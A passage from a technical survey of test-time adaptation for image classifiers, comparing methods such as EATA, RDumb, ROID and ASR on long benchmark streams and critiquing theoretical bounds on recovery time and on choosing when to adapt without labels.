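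Press and colleagues measured how this penalty affects accuracy. On a stream of 750,000 corrupted images, EATA reached an accuracy of 41.8% with its usual λ of 2,000 and 46.7% with λ = 100. On the hardest of their much longer streams, the weaker penalty reduced accuracy from 8.7% to 3.8%. The setting that adapts best in a short test can therefore be less accurate in a long deployment.

Besides searching for stable parameter values, as described earlier, SAR filters out uncertain inputs and resets the model if its predictions become extremely confident. These steps make it adapt more slowly than a method that only filters, as the table below shows.

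After each update, ROID mixes a little of the source model back into the current one. If it mixes in 1% each time and every update pushes a weight by the same amount u, the weight settles at 99u from its source value, however long the stream lasts. This limits the damage from a persistent error, but it limits a persistent correction just as much. A related method, CMF, lets the source model follow the adapted one. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that this makes little difference on easy and medium streams, but that accuracy on very hard ones is 12.5% with ROID and 0.9% with CMF. A source model that moves can apparently drift along with the errors.

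RDumb leaves the updates unrestricted but restores all the source parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It adapts with ETA, which is EATA without the penalty. This works because ETA adapts fast. In tests on single corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. On validation streams, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so within this range, resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting too rarely.

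Resets can lower accuracy at first. On the hardest streams, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by an average of 11.6 points. The others raised it by an average of 4.3 points. Overall, a reset initially lowered accuracy by about two points on average, a loss that later gains have to offset. After a harmful reset, accuracy took an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier level.

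### Streams that repeat

A reset also discards what the model learned about conditions that may return. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) describes PeTTA, a method for streams in which conditions recur. PeTTA pulls the model towards its source parameters more strongly the further it has moved from them, so a model that has moved little can still adapt fairly freely.

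Hoang and colleagues compared PeTTA against periodic resetting on four image datasets. PeTTA had a lower error than resetting at every interval they tried, even when the resets came exactly at the boundaries between conditions, which an operator would not normally know.

Lim and colleagues tested PeTTA and other methods on two recurring streams. One repeats four severe ImageNet corruptions 20 times, and the other repeats four different types of image. The table gives percentage accuracies on the first and last passes.

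| Method | Corruptions, first pass | Corruptions, 20th pass | Image types, first pass | Image types, 20th pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.1 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| ETA | 30.6 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| EATA | 31.3 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| CoTTA | 18.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| SAR | 24.4 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 33.1 |
| PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.4 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
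| ROID with periodic resets | 35.6 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

PeTTA is stable on both streams and improves on the second, where ETA and SAR lose seven to eight points. But on the first stream, it gains little over the frozen model compared with the other methods. CoTTA also starts slowly there but almost catches up with ROID by the last pass. ROID adapts quickly and keeps improving a little, but adding resets removes most of that improvement.

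PeTTA's strong result against resetting probably depends on which method was reset. Hoang and colleagues added the resets to RoTTA, a cautious method that reached only 12.5% accuracy on the first pass through the corruptions in tests by Lim and colleagues. A slow method takes a long time to recover from a reset, whereas ETA regains most of its accuracy within a few hundred batches.

### Seven and a half million images

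Short tests can miss a slow decline, and so can tests whose difficulty varies. Press and colleagues therefore created a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each ImageNet picture has two kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. One gradually weakens while the other grows stronger, then a third replaces the first, and so on. To keep the difficulty nearly constant, they chose combinations based on a frozen network's accuracy on 463 million corrupted images.

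The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, on which the frozen network's accuracy is about 34%, 17% and 2%. Each level has three speeds of change and three orders of corruption, which makes 27 streams in total, each with 7.5 million images. The earlier standard test joins 15 corruptions one after another and is a tenth as long as each of these streams.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 network. RPL, SLR and CPL are other self-training methods, and all methods recompute the normalisation statistics for each batch.

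| Method | Earlier test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
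| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent, RPL, SLR, CPL and CoTTA were worse than the frozen model at every level of CCC, and ETA was worse at two of the three levels. On the earlier test, ETA came second and CoTTA had nearly twice the frozen model's accuracy, so that test would have been misleading about both. Recomputing only the statistics beat the frozen model everywhere. This method carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so its errors cannot accumulate.

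EATA was more accurate than the frozen model in this table, but not with every network. With a vision transformer, it reached 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb. Doubling EATA's penalty reduced its accuracy to 16.5%. RDumb also did worse than the frozen model with a Swin transformer on the hard streams, reaching 8.0% compared with 9.3%. A reset prevents errors from building up beyond 1,000 batches, but adaptation can still reduce accuracy within that time.

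How quickly a method fails depends on the data. Tent failed on CCC, which uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images. Lim and colleagues suspect that fewer classes make collapse more likely, because some methods declined on their second recurring stream, which has 109 classes. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the number of classes is not the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 has only ten.

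### Newer methods against plain resetting

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 beat periodic resets, but the clearest improvement on the hardest streams comes from a better way of resetting. Lim and colleagues propose ASR (Adaptive and Selective Reset), which measures how strongly the predictions in a batch concentrate on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR restores the layers nearest the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards their averages from before the resets.

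The table shows average accuracies in per cent on CCC from the same study. "Resets" means restoring the whole model every 1,000 batches. ReservoirTTA is a 2025 method for evolving and recurring streams.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA with resets (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ReservoirTTA | 48.9 | 42.0 | 1.2 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID alone | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
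| ROID with resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ROID alone beats RDumb slightly on the easy and medium streams and by about three points on the hard ones. ReservoirTTA improves on resets on the medium streams but does worse on the hard ones, where ETA with ReservoirTTA is only about as accurate as the frozen model. REM, another 2025 method, shows a similar pattern with a vision transformer. It reached 66.2% accuracy on the easy streams, compared with 60.0% for RDumb, but only 11.0% on the hard ones, where RDumb reached 23.3% and the frozen model 14.8%. An operator who doesn't know how hard the stream will become may therefore still prefer simple resets.

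ASR's lead on the hard streams is large, but Lim and colleagues chose its settings on part of one such stream, which may favour it there. ASR also takes about 0.20 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID with resets. In a smaller comparison that averaged the three levels, accuracy was 35.4% both for ROID with periodic resets and for a version of ASR that chose its own reset times but always restored every layer. The complete ASR reached 38.3%. Better timing alone therefore did not raise accuracy, and the gain came from also keeping part of the adapted network.

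The timing of resets matters more when conditions change irregularly. In a variant of the hard streams where each corruption lasts for a random time, periodic resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also replaces the fixed schedule with resets triggered by changes in the entropy or the distribution of the predictions. Its accuracy was two to three points higher than RDumb's on the medium level of CCC. These runs had one million images each, so they are weaker evidence about very long deployments than the original streams of 7.5 million.

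*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports results comparable to RDumb's, while some other recent alternatives claim higher accuracy. Its method has no reset interval to tune. The paper criticises periodic resets mainly because accuracy drops sharply after each one, which is not visible in an average over millions of images.

The exact rankings also depend on the implementation. EATA reached 8.7% accuracy on the hard streams in the tests by Press and colleagues but only 0.8% in those by Lim and colleagues. This difference is larger than most differences between competing methods. RDumb's accuracy was almost the same in both, at 9.6% and 9.8%.

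## How long recovery takes after a shift

A model can perform badly for many consecutive rounds and still have a low average error over a long stream. For example, an average excess error of 1% over 10,000 rounds could come from 200 consecutive rounds at 50% and no excess error in the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore study how long an adapting model needs to recover after a shift.

### Recovery complexity

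Suppose the distribution changes once and then stays fixed. Let Eₜ be the model's excess risk t rounds later, relative to the competitor that minimises the expected proxy loss near the initial parameters. The recovery complexity τ(ε, δ) is the smallest t for which

P(Eᵤ > ε) ≤ δ in every round u ≥ t.

If τ(0.05, 0.1) is 200, each round from round 200 on has at most a 10% chance of an excess risk above 0.05. This limit applies to each round separately, so a method meets it if it fails permanently in one deployment out of ten and works perfectly in the other nine, or if it has an occasional bad round in every deployment.

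### The alignment condition

An algorithm without labels can follow only the gradient of its proxy loss ψ, so recovery depends on how well this gradient matches that of the true risk R. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for all parameters θ near the initial ones,

⟨∇ψ(θ), ∇R(θ)⟩ ≥ α ‖∇R(θ)‖² − ζ,

where ψ(θ) is the expected proxy loss. The inner product on the left is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case a small enough step against the proxy gradient also lowers the true risk. The number α > 0 is the strength of the alignment, and ζ ≥ 0 allows for bias. If the proxy gradient is always 0.2 times the true one, then α = 0.2 and ζ = 0. With a positive ζ, the proxy gradient may point the wrong way wherever ‖∇R‖² is below ζ/α, which includes the region around the best parameters.

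Checking how well the gradients match requires labels, as it does for the side task in test-time training. Doubling the proxy loss ψ doubles α, but it also doubles the noise in the gradient, so recovery does not get faster.

The theory also requires the proxy loss to be strongly convex near the initial parameters, but entropy is strongly convex only in some regions. In the earlier logistic example, entropy is highest at the boundary between the classes and falls on both sides, so it is not convex there.

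### What a correlated batch is worth

Temporal correlation makes each batch less informative. Zhou and colleagues measure it with a mixing coefficient φ(i), the most that knowledge of the past can change the probability of any event i or more steps ahead. They assume that φ(i) ≤ qⁱ for some mixing parameter q below 1. The covariance between two gradients i steps apart is then at most 2σ²q^(i/2), where σ² is the variance of a single gradient. Adding up all the pairs in a batch of B inputs shows that their average has a variance of at most Cσ²/B, with

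C = 1 + 4√q / (1 − √q).

The batch is therefore equivalent to at least B/C independent inputs. For a batch of 64, this minimum is about 13 when q = 0.25 (C = 5) and about 1.7 when q = 0.81 (C = 37).

The formula underestimates how much a batch is worth. With q = 0.81, it counts a batch of 16 as 0.43 of an independent input, although the average of 16 gradients is never noisier than a single one. The formula's assumption holds, for example, when each gradient takes one of two equally likely values and tends to repeat the previous one, so that the correlation at distance i is 0.81ⁱ. But in that case a batch of 64 is worth about seven independent inputs.

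A more serious limitation is that the analysis treats correlation purely as extra noise. It assumes that each batch's gradient is correct on average, whatever came before. But if a wildlife camera has just recorded a batch of foxes, the next batch will probably contain foxes too, so its expected gradient differs from that of the whole distribution.

### Bounds on the recovery time

The lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns about the new distribution only through noisy proxy gradients. Its recovery time is at least of the order of

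(C/B) · 1 / (α (√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²).

With ζ = 0, this is of order C/(Bα²ε). The proof again compares two worlds. In both, the true risk is ½(θ − m)² plus a constant, but the correct answer m is 0 in one and Δ in the other. With ζ = 0, the model has recovered only when θ is within √(2ε) of m. If Δ = 2√(2ε), only the exact midpoint meets this limit in both worlds, so the algorithm has to distinguish between them. The proxy gradients in the two worlds differ by αΔ, and their average over t batches has a standard error of at most σ√(C/(Bt)). Telling the worlds apart therefore takes on the order of σ²C/(Bα²Δ²) = σ²C/(8Bα²ε) batches.

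For the upper bound, Zhou and colleagues analyse plain gradient descent on the proxy loss, with one step of fixed size η per batch. Each step reduces the expected excess risk by a share proportional to ηα but also adds noise. To keep the accumulated noise below ε, η must be proportional to αεB/C. The number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηα), so the recovery time is at most of the order of

(C/(Bα²ε)) · log((D + ε)/ε),

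where D is the largest size of the shift in Wasserstein distance. This requires ζ to be small relative to ε and δ.

The two bounds agree when ζ = 0, apart from the logarithm. Halving α quadruples the recovery time, because each step makes half as much progress and must also be half as long. Doubling the batch size halves the time, while a correlation factor of 37 multiplies it by 37. The size of the shift matters much less, since raising D from 0.1 to 1 with ε = 0.01 only roughly doubles the upper bound. In a plain-language summary, Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which faster adaptation requires enough useful information from the unlabelled data.

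The upper and lower bounds agree only for a fixed δ. The full upper bound also contains a factor of 1/δ, so lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it more than tenfold. The same change multiplies the lower bound by only 1.5.

The upper bound also requires BG² ≤ Cσ², where G is the greatest possible length of a gradient. If σ² is the actual variance of the gradient, the theorem covers only effective batch sizes B/C of at most 1, because that variance cannot exceed G². For larger sizes, the proof gives a recovery time that no longer falls as the batch grows.

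### A simulated recovery

Zhou and colleagues checked the scaling in a simulation with one parameter, whose best value jumps from 0 to 3. The proxy gradient is α times the true gradient plus a small fixed bias and independent noise. The table gives the average number of rounds until recovery over 100 runs.

| α | Batch size | Lower bound | Measured | Upper-bound formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 59.0 | 322.0 | 311.9 |
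| 0.10 | 16 | 15.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 65.2 | 323.5 | 311.9 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 16.3 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The measured times are roughly proportional to 1/α² and 1/B, and they are about five times the lower bound. Some exceed the values in the last column, which equal σ² log 4 / (Bα²ε). This does not contradict the theorem, because the formula omits the theorem's constants and its dependence on δ.

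Recovery times fall as batch size grows, which suggests that the 1/B scaling holds beyond the cases the theorem covers. But the simulation assumes the alignment condition and has no temporal correlation, so it tests the algebra, and real proxy losses may behave differently.

### What a biased proxy costs

A larger proxy bias ζ makes Zhou and colleagues' lower bound smaller. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,250 C/B for ζ = 0 but only about 105 C/B for ζ = 0.01, leaving out constants. The bound therefore does not support their interpretation of it as evidence of an error floor, an excess risk that no algorithm can get below when the proxy is biased. A bound that proved such a floor would become infinite below some positive ε, but this one rises only to 125 C/B as ε shrinks to zero with ζ fixed at 0.01.

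Zhou and colleagues also state that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if ζ/(αμ) exceeds εδ/2, where μ measures how strongly the losses curve. Their proof for gradient descent needs the ratio to stay within this limit, but their other assumptions imply that recovery is possible above it. The competitor is the minimizer of a strongly convex proxy loss, and gradient descent with shrinking steps converges to it, so the excess risk approaches zero for any ζ.

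Excess risk is measured against the model that minimizes the proxy loss, so it leaves out the error caused by the proxy's bias. Suppose the true risk is ½θ² and the proxy gradient is 0.2θ + 0.1. The best parameter is 0, but the proxy loss has its minimum at −0.5, where the true risk is 0.125. A frozen model at θ = 0.2 has a risk of only 0.02, so its excess risk is −0.105. Moving the parameter from 0.2 to −0.5 makes the model worse but counts as a complete recovery under the theory. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that the competitor's risk exceeds that of the best nearby model by at most ζ/(2αμ).

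### Alignment on image benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also measured alignment in networks adapted with Tent, using entropy as the proxy and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, as the true loss. They divided the inner product of the two gradients by the squared length of the true loss's gradient. In the last three rows, the ImageNet-C stream is temporally correlated, and a smaller β means stronger correlation.

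| Stream | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions improved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | +22.96 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | +14.13 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 |
| ImageNet-C, β = 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger alignment goes with larger gains. This is true across the four ImageNet-C rows but not across the three datasets, where CIFAR-10-C has by far the weakest alignment and the largest gain. One likely reason is that most of Tent's improvement on CIFAR-10-C comes from recomputing the normalisation statistics, which does not use the entropy gradient. The alignment measure also depends on the scale of both gradients, which may differ between datasets.

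Under the strongest correlation, alignment is negative and Tent lowers accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Zhou and colleagues call this a collapse and argue that the sign of the alignment separates success from failure. The evidence for a clean separation is thin, because only one setting has a negative average alignment. At β = 0.01 the average is positive, but Tent fails to improve accuracy on three of the corruptions.

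The theory also misses part of this result. In the bounds, correlation slows recovery by raising C but leaves α unchanged. In the experiment, correlation reduces the alignment itself until the updates do harm, and waiting longer does not help. An effective batch size of 1.7 may therefore understate how much a strongly correlated batch harms adaptation, even though the formula for C overestimates the noise.

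### From one shift to a whole stream

Most streams keep changing after the first shift, so Zhou and colleagues divide the stream into segments and treat the distribution within each segment as constant. A new segment begins when the distribution has moved more than D/2 from where it was at the start of the current segment. If V_T is the total Wasserstein distance the distribution moves over the stream, the number of shifts K is at most 2V_T/D, rounded up.

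The model may exceed the target at any time during the τ rounds after each shift, and with probability at most δ in later rounds. Averaged over T rounds, the probability of an excess risk above ε is therefore at most

ρ = δ + (K + 1) · τ(ε − ΛD, δ) / T,

where Λ converts a distance between distributions into a difference in risk. Subtracting ΛD allows for the movement within each segment.

Suppose T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and recovery takes 100 rounds. With nine shifts, ρ is 0.05 + 10 × 100/10,000, or 15%. With 99 shifts, each segment lasts 100 rounds on average, so the model may spend the whole stream recovering, and the bound exceeds 100%.

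For a steady drift, a smaller D means smaller segments and more recoveries, but a larger D leaves less of ε for the algorithm. Suppose the stream moves by v per round, Λ is 1 and recovery to an excess risk of ε takes 1/ε rounds. The best choice is then D = ε/2, and the share of rounds spent recovering is 8v/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. For ε = 0.1, the share is 8% at v = 0.0001 and 80% at v = 0.001.

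The theorem extends the result from one shift to a whole stream by assuming that the algorithm recovers within τ rounds on every segment. The bound for a single shift does not prove this assumption, because it requires the distribution to stay constant after the shift, while the distribution in a real stream keeps changing within each segment.

### Recovery guarantees and dynamic regret

A bound on the share of bad rounds also limits dynamic regret. If the excess risk never exceeds M, the average regret per round is at most ε + Mρ. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.15 and M = 1, the bound is 0.25. If neither ε nor ρ falls as the stream gets longer, the bound on total regret grows linearly with T.

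Zhou and colleagues conclude that persistent shifts force linear regret, but their theorem gives only an upper bound, and the actual regret could be much smaller. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) provide the missing lower bound in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, for a problem where the algorithm receives noisy values or gradients of the true cost after each decision. No algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero if the total change in the cost function over the stream grows in proportion to T, though some algorithm can if the change grows more slowly.

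The gradient of a perfectly aligned proxy is the true gradient multiplied by α, so the proxy gives an algorithm much the same information as in that problem. Persistent movement can therefore force linear regret even with labels or an ideal proxy. For strongly convex costs and noisy gradients, Besbes and colleagues show that the best guaranteed regret is of order √(V_T T), where V_T is now the total change in the cost function. Without movement, it is of order log T. For T = 10,000 and V_T = 1, these bounds are 100 and about 9, ignoring constants.

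The guarantee for ACCOUS by Zhang and colleagues fits these results. It ensures that the average excess risk goes to zero with more data only if the stream's total movement grows more slowly than T.

The guarantees for ACCOUS and for proxy-based adaptation differ more when the proxy is biased. ACCOUS estimates the true risk from labelled source data and is measured against the model with the lowest true risk in each round. In the biased-proxy example, a model at θ = −0.5 has an excess risk of zero under the definition in Zhou and colleagues and 0.125 under the one in Zhang and colleagues. The lower bound on recovery time does not apply to ACCOUS, because ACCOUS uses more than proxy gradients.

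An average guarantee also limits the number of bad rounds. If the excess risk over the best model in each round averages 0.02, it can exceed 0.1 in at most 20% of rounds. Those rounds may all be consecutive, so the average alone does not give a recovery time.

The stronger guarantee for ACCOUS requires exact covariate shift and a bounded density ratio of the assumed form. The alignment condition does not require covariate shift, and Zhou and colleagues measure shifts in inputs and labels together, so in principle their theory also covers concept drift. But the proxy gradient is the same in Worlds A and C, while the true gradient can differ. The condition can therefore hold in one world and fail in the other.

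## When leaving the model unchanged is better

Every label-free update replaces something the model learned from labelled data with an estimate from a limited number of unlabelled inputs. If the input distribution has barely shifted, noise in that estimate can add more error than the update removes. In *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) calculate the break-even point for a very simple update and ask whether an operator can tell from unlabelled inputs which side of it a deployment is on.

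### How large a shift has to be

Their model has one feature and two equally common classes. In the source data, the feature is normally distributed around μ in the positive class and around −μ in the negative class, with standard deviation σ, so the best threshold is 0. After deployment, both classes move by δ. The frozen model keeps its threshold at 0. Recentring moves the threshold to the mean of n unlabelled inputs and uses it to classify new ones.

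With unlimited inputs, the mean would equal δ and recentring would restore the original error rate. The mean of a finite batch misses δ by a random amount with variance

(μ² + σ²) / n.

The σ² term comes from the spread within each class, and the μ² term comes from chance variation in the mix of classes between batches. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the mix accounts for four fifths of the variance. A batch of 16 with ten positive and six negative inputs has an expected mean 0.5 above δ. If every batch contained eight of each, only the σ² term would remain.

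The frozen threshold is off by δ, and the recentred one by the sampling error of the mean. For small distances, the extra error rate is proportional to the square of the distance. Recentring therefore has the lower expected error when δ² exceeds the variance of the mean, or

|δ| > √(μ² + σ²) / √n,

apart from a correction of order n^(−3/2). Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one such boundary for every batch size. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, it is about 0.56 for 16 inputs, 0.28 for 64 and 0.14 for 256. The table applies their exact formulas to four shifts and gives error rates in per cent.

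| Shift δ | Frozen | Recentred, n = 16 | Recentred, n = 64 | Recentred, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The rule is hard to apply because the boundary equals the standard error of the batch mean. Even without shift, about a third of batches of 16 have a mean at least 0.56 from 0. Pooling several batches involves the same trade-off as the window calculation for density ratios.

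Recentring can work in real networks when the shift is large enough. NEO, which moves a network's features back to the origin, raised the accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% after one batch of 64 images. Jhawar and Wang stress that their one-dimensional rule is a theoretical device and not a model of NEO.

### One mean, two causes

Label shift also changes the mean, so a change in the mean does not show that the classes have moved. If a share π of the examples is positive, the mean is μ(2π − 1). With μ = 2 and π = 75%, the mean is 1, the same as if both classes had moved by 1.

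The two cases need opposite responses. When positive inputs become more common, the best threshold moves down, because an ambiguous input is now more likely to be positive. With σ = 1, the best threshold falls to −0.27, but recentring raises the threshold to 1. The table gives the error rates in per cent, assuming unlimited inputs for estimating the mean.

| Why the mean is 1 | Frozen | Recentred |
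|---|---|---|
| Both classes moved by 1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| The positive class rose to 75% | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Jhawar and Wang prove that recentring on the true mean always does worse than the frozen threshold when only the class frequencies have changed. More inputs only make the estimate of the mean more precise, so they do not resolve the ambiguity, which comes from reducing the batch to its mean. A histogram would distinguish the two cases, because the inputs cluster around −1 and 3 in the first row and around −2 and 2 in the second.

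If the feature is the whole input, neither row is covariate shift, because p(y | x) changes in both. Under covariate shift, an input at 0 would still be equally likely to belong to either class, so 0 would remain the best threshold however the inputs moved, and recentring could only do harm. Recentring instead assumes that both classes move together. This can happen under covariate shift only if the input also contains something that accounts for the movement, such as the sensor's age in the earlier example.

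### Choosing an action from unlabelled evidence

An operator could try to decide for each deployment whether to adapt and with which method. Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues (2026) propose in *MORPHEUS* to make this choice before running any method. They point out that no method is best for every shift, that several fail badly on certain corruptions, and that running all of them would take too much computation. MORPHEUS predicts each method's performance from the entropy of the frozen model's predictions and from neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's features to form tight clusters, one per class.

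Jhawar and Wang ask when such evidence is sufficient. Suppose two deployments have the same distribution of evidence but different best actions. By the two-world argument, a selector chooses each action equally often in both, so it is wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two. If every wrong choice raises the error rate by at least Δ, the average loss is at least Δ/2. A small difference between the evidence distributions lowers this bound only slightly. If their total variation distance is 0.2, every selector is still wrong at least 40% of the time on average.

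These averages give both deployments equal weight, so knowing in advance that one of them is rare would lower the expected error, as with Worlds A and B. Choosing an action also requires less information than estimating its error rate, because it is enough to know that one action is best in every deployment that fits the evidence.

A selector can also create the ambiguity by discarding information. For example, average entropy does not depend on the order of the inputs, but Tent's results do, because Tent updates the model after each batch. Jhawar and Wang therefore built pairs of streams with the same images, one shuffled and one in a temporally correlated order. They compared five actions: keeping the model frozen, updating the normalisation statistics, and running Tent, ROID or DeYO. DeYO is an entropy method that uses altered copies of each image to decide which images to learn from.

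On CIFAR-100-C, the best action changed with the order in 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, it changed in 33 of 36. The frozen model's error was the same for both orders, so only the effect of adapting differed. Across all streams in the study, including unpaired ones, keeping the model frozen was the best action in 339 of 675 on CIFAR-100-C and 41 of 90 on DomainNet-126. These shares depend on the mix of streams that Jhawar and Wang built, so they do not measure how often adaptation fails in practice.

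The table shows how much higher the selectors' error was, on average, than that of the best action for each stream, in percentage points. The order-aware summary records how the frozen model's outputs change from one part of the stream to the next.

| Evidence used | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| None, always the frozen model | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| MORPHEUS, entropy only | 4.14 | 4.89 |
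| MORPHEUS, neural collapse (better of two versions) | 1.17 | not reported |
| Summary that ignores order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Order-aware summary | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, choosing by entropy was worse than never adapting. Order-aware evidence helped greatly on both DomainNet-126 and CIFAR-100-C. In the 82 CIFAR-100-C pairs that Jhawar and Wang class as strong reversals, the order-aware selector changed its choice 93% of the time. The MORPHEUS selectors never changed theirs, because their evidence was the same for both orders.

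On DomainNet-126, the order-aware selector's 93.3% accuracy is no better than that of a rule that only detected correlation. The frozen model was best in all 36 correlated streams, and ROID was best in 48 of the 54 shuffled ones, so such a rule would choose correctly in 84 of 90 streams. A summary of 11 numbers did equally well. The selectors also learned from measured errors on other corruptions or image types, so an operator would need labelled streams of a similar kind to train one.

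The order-aware selector's advantage disappeared when Jhawar and Wang generated the CIFAR-100-C streams at random instead of constructing matched pairs. It then lost 0.34 points on average, while the two neural-collapse versions of MORPHEUS lost 0.21 and 0.29. The order of a stream is useful evidence only if it distinguishes deployments that need different actions.

The best action can also depend on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C streams, it differed between batches of 20 and batches of 200 in half the cases. Jhawar and Wang list among the limits of their study that the experiments used one main family of source models and only five possible actions. Reversals could be much more or less frequent elsewhere, but these examples show that evidence without order can be insufficient.

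### Choosing settings without labels

An operator who has chosen an adaptation method still has to choose its learning rate and other settings. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, compared methods using the settings that scored best on the test labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, object that choosing settings this way overstates what an operator can achieve and may favour methods with more settings to tune. They compared several ways of choosing settings for seven adaptation methods on five datasets.

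The table gives Tent's accuracy in per cent. Each column after the frozen model's uses a different criterion to choose among eight combinations of learning rate and momentum.

| Test data | Frozen | Lowest entropy | Accuracy on source data | Accuracy on 100 test labels | Accuracy on all test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6 | 5.3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 1.5 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
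| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 8.2 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.7 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |

Choosing the settings with the lowest entropy works poorly for Tent, because a collapsed model can have very low entropy. Choosing by consistency, the agreement between predictions for altered copies of the same image, worked much better and gave 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. But it failed for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. On ImageNet-C, the settings chosen this way gave 3.9% accuracy, while the best settings reached 33.3%. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend that operators without any labels judge a method by a quantity it does not optimise.

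This advice is less reliable on long streams. Measuring how densely the features cluster identified the best settings for AdaContrast on the ordinary ImageNet-R test, which contains artistic renderings of objects. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test images ten times, the same method led to settings with 7.4% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for the frozen model.

Another option is to tune on a labeled dataset and reuse the settings elsewhere. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends doing this with a held-out part of ImageNet-C. Cygert and colleagues got mixed results. Settings tuned on CIFAR-100-C gave EATA an accuracy of 14.6% on ImageNet-C, below the frozen model's 18.0%, while the best settings gave 36.0%. Settings tuned on ImageNet-C worked well for Tent on CIFAR-100-C, but when the stream was ten times as long, its accuracy was 28.7% instead of a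 possible 60.4%.

Tuning cannot help where no available setting beats the frozen model. On DomainNet-126, six of the seven methods were less accurate than the frozen model even with settings chosen using all the test labels. Noisy statistics may be part of the reason, since each batch had only ten images. On ImageNetV2, the best settings improved Tent by only 0.2 points, and settings chosen with 100 labels left it a point less accurate than the frozen model. An accuracy estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about five points there, so it can be used to reject a collapsed model but not to confirm such a small gain.

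The problem extends beyond image classification to the segmentation of medical images. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate strongly under shifts and noise. Tuning based on them therefore gives unstable results across medical centres.

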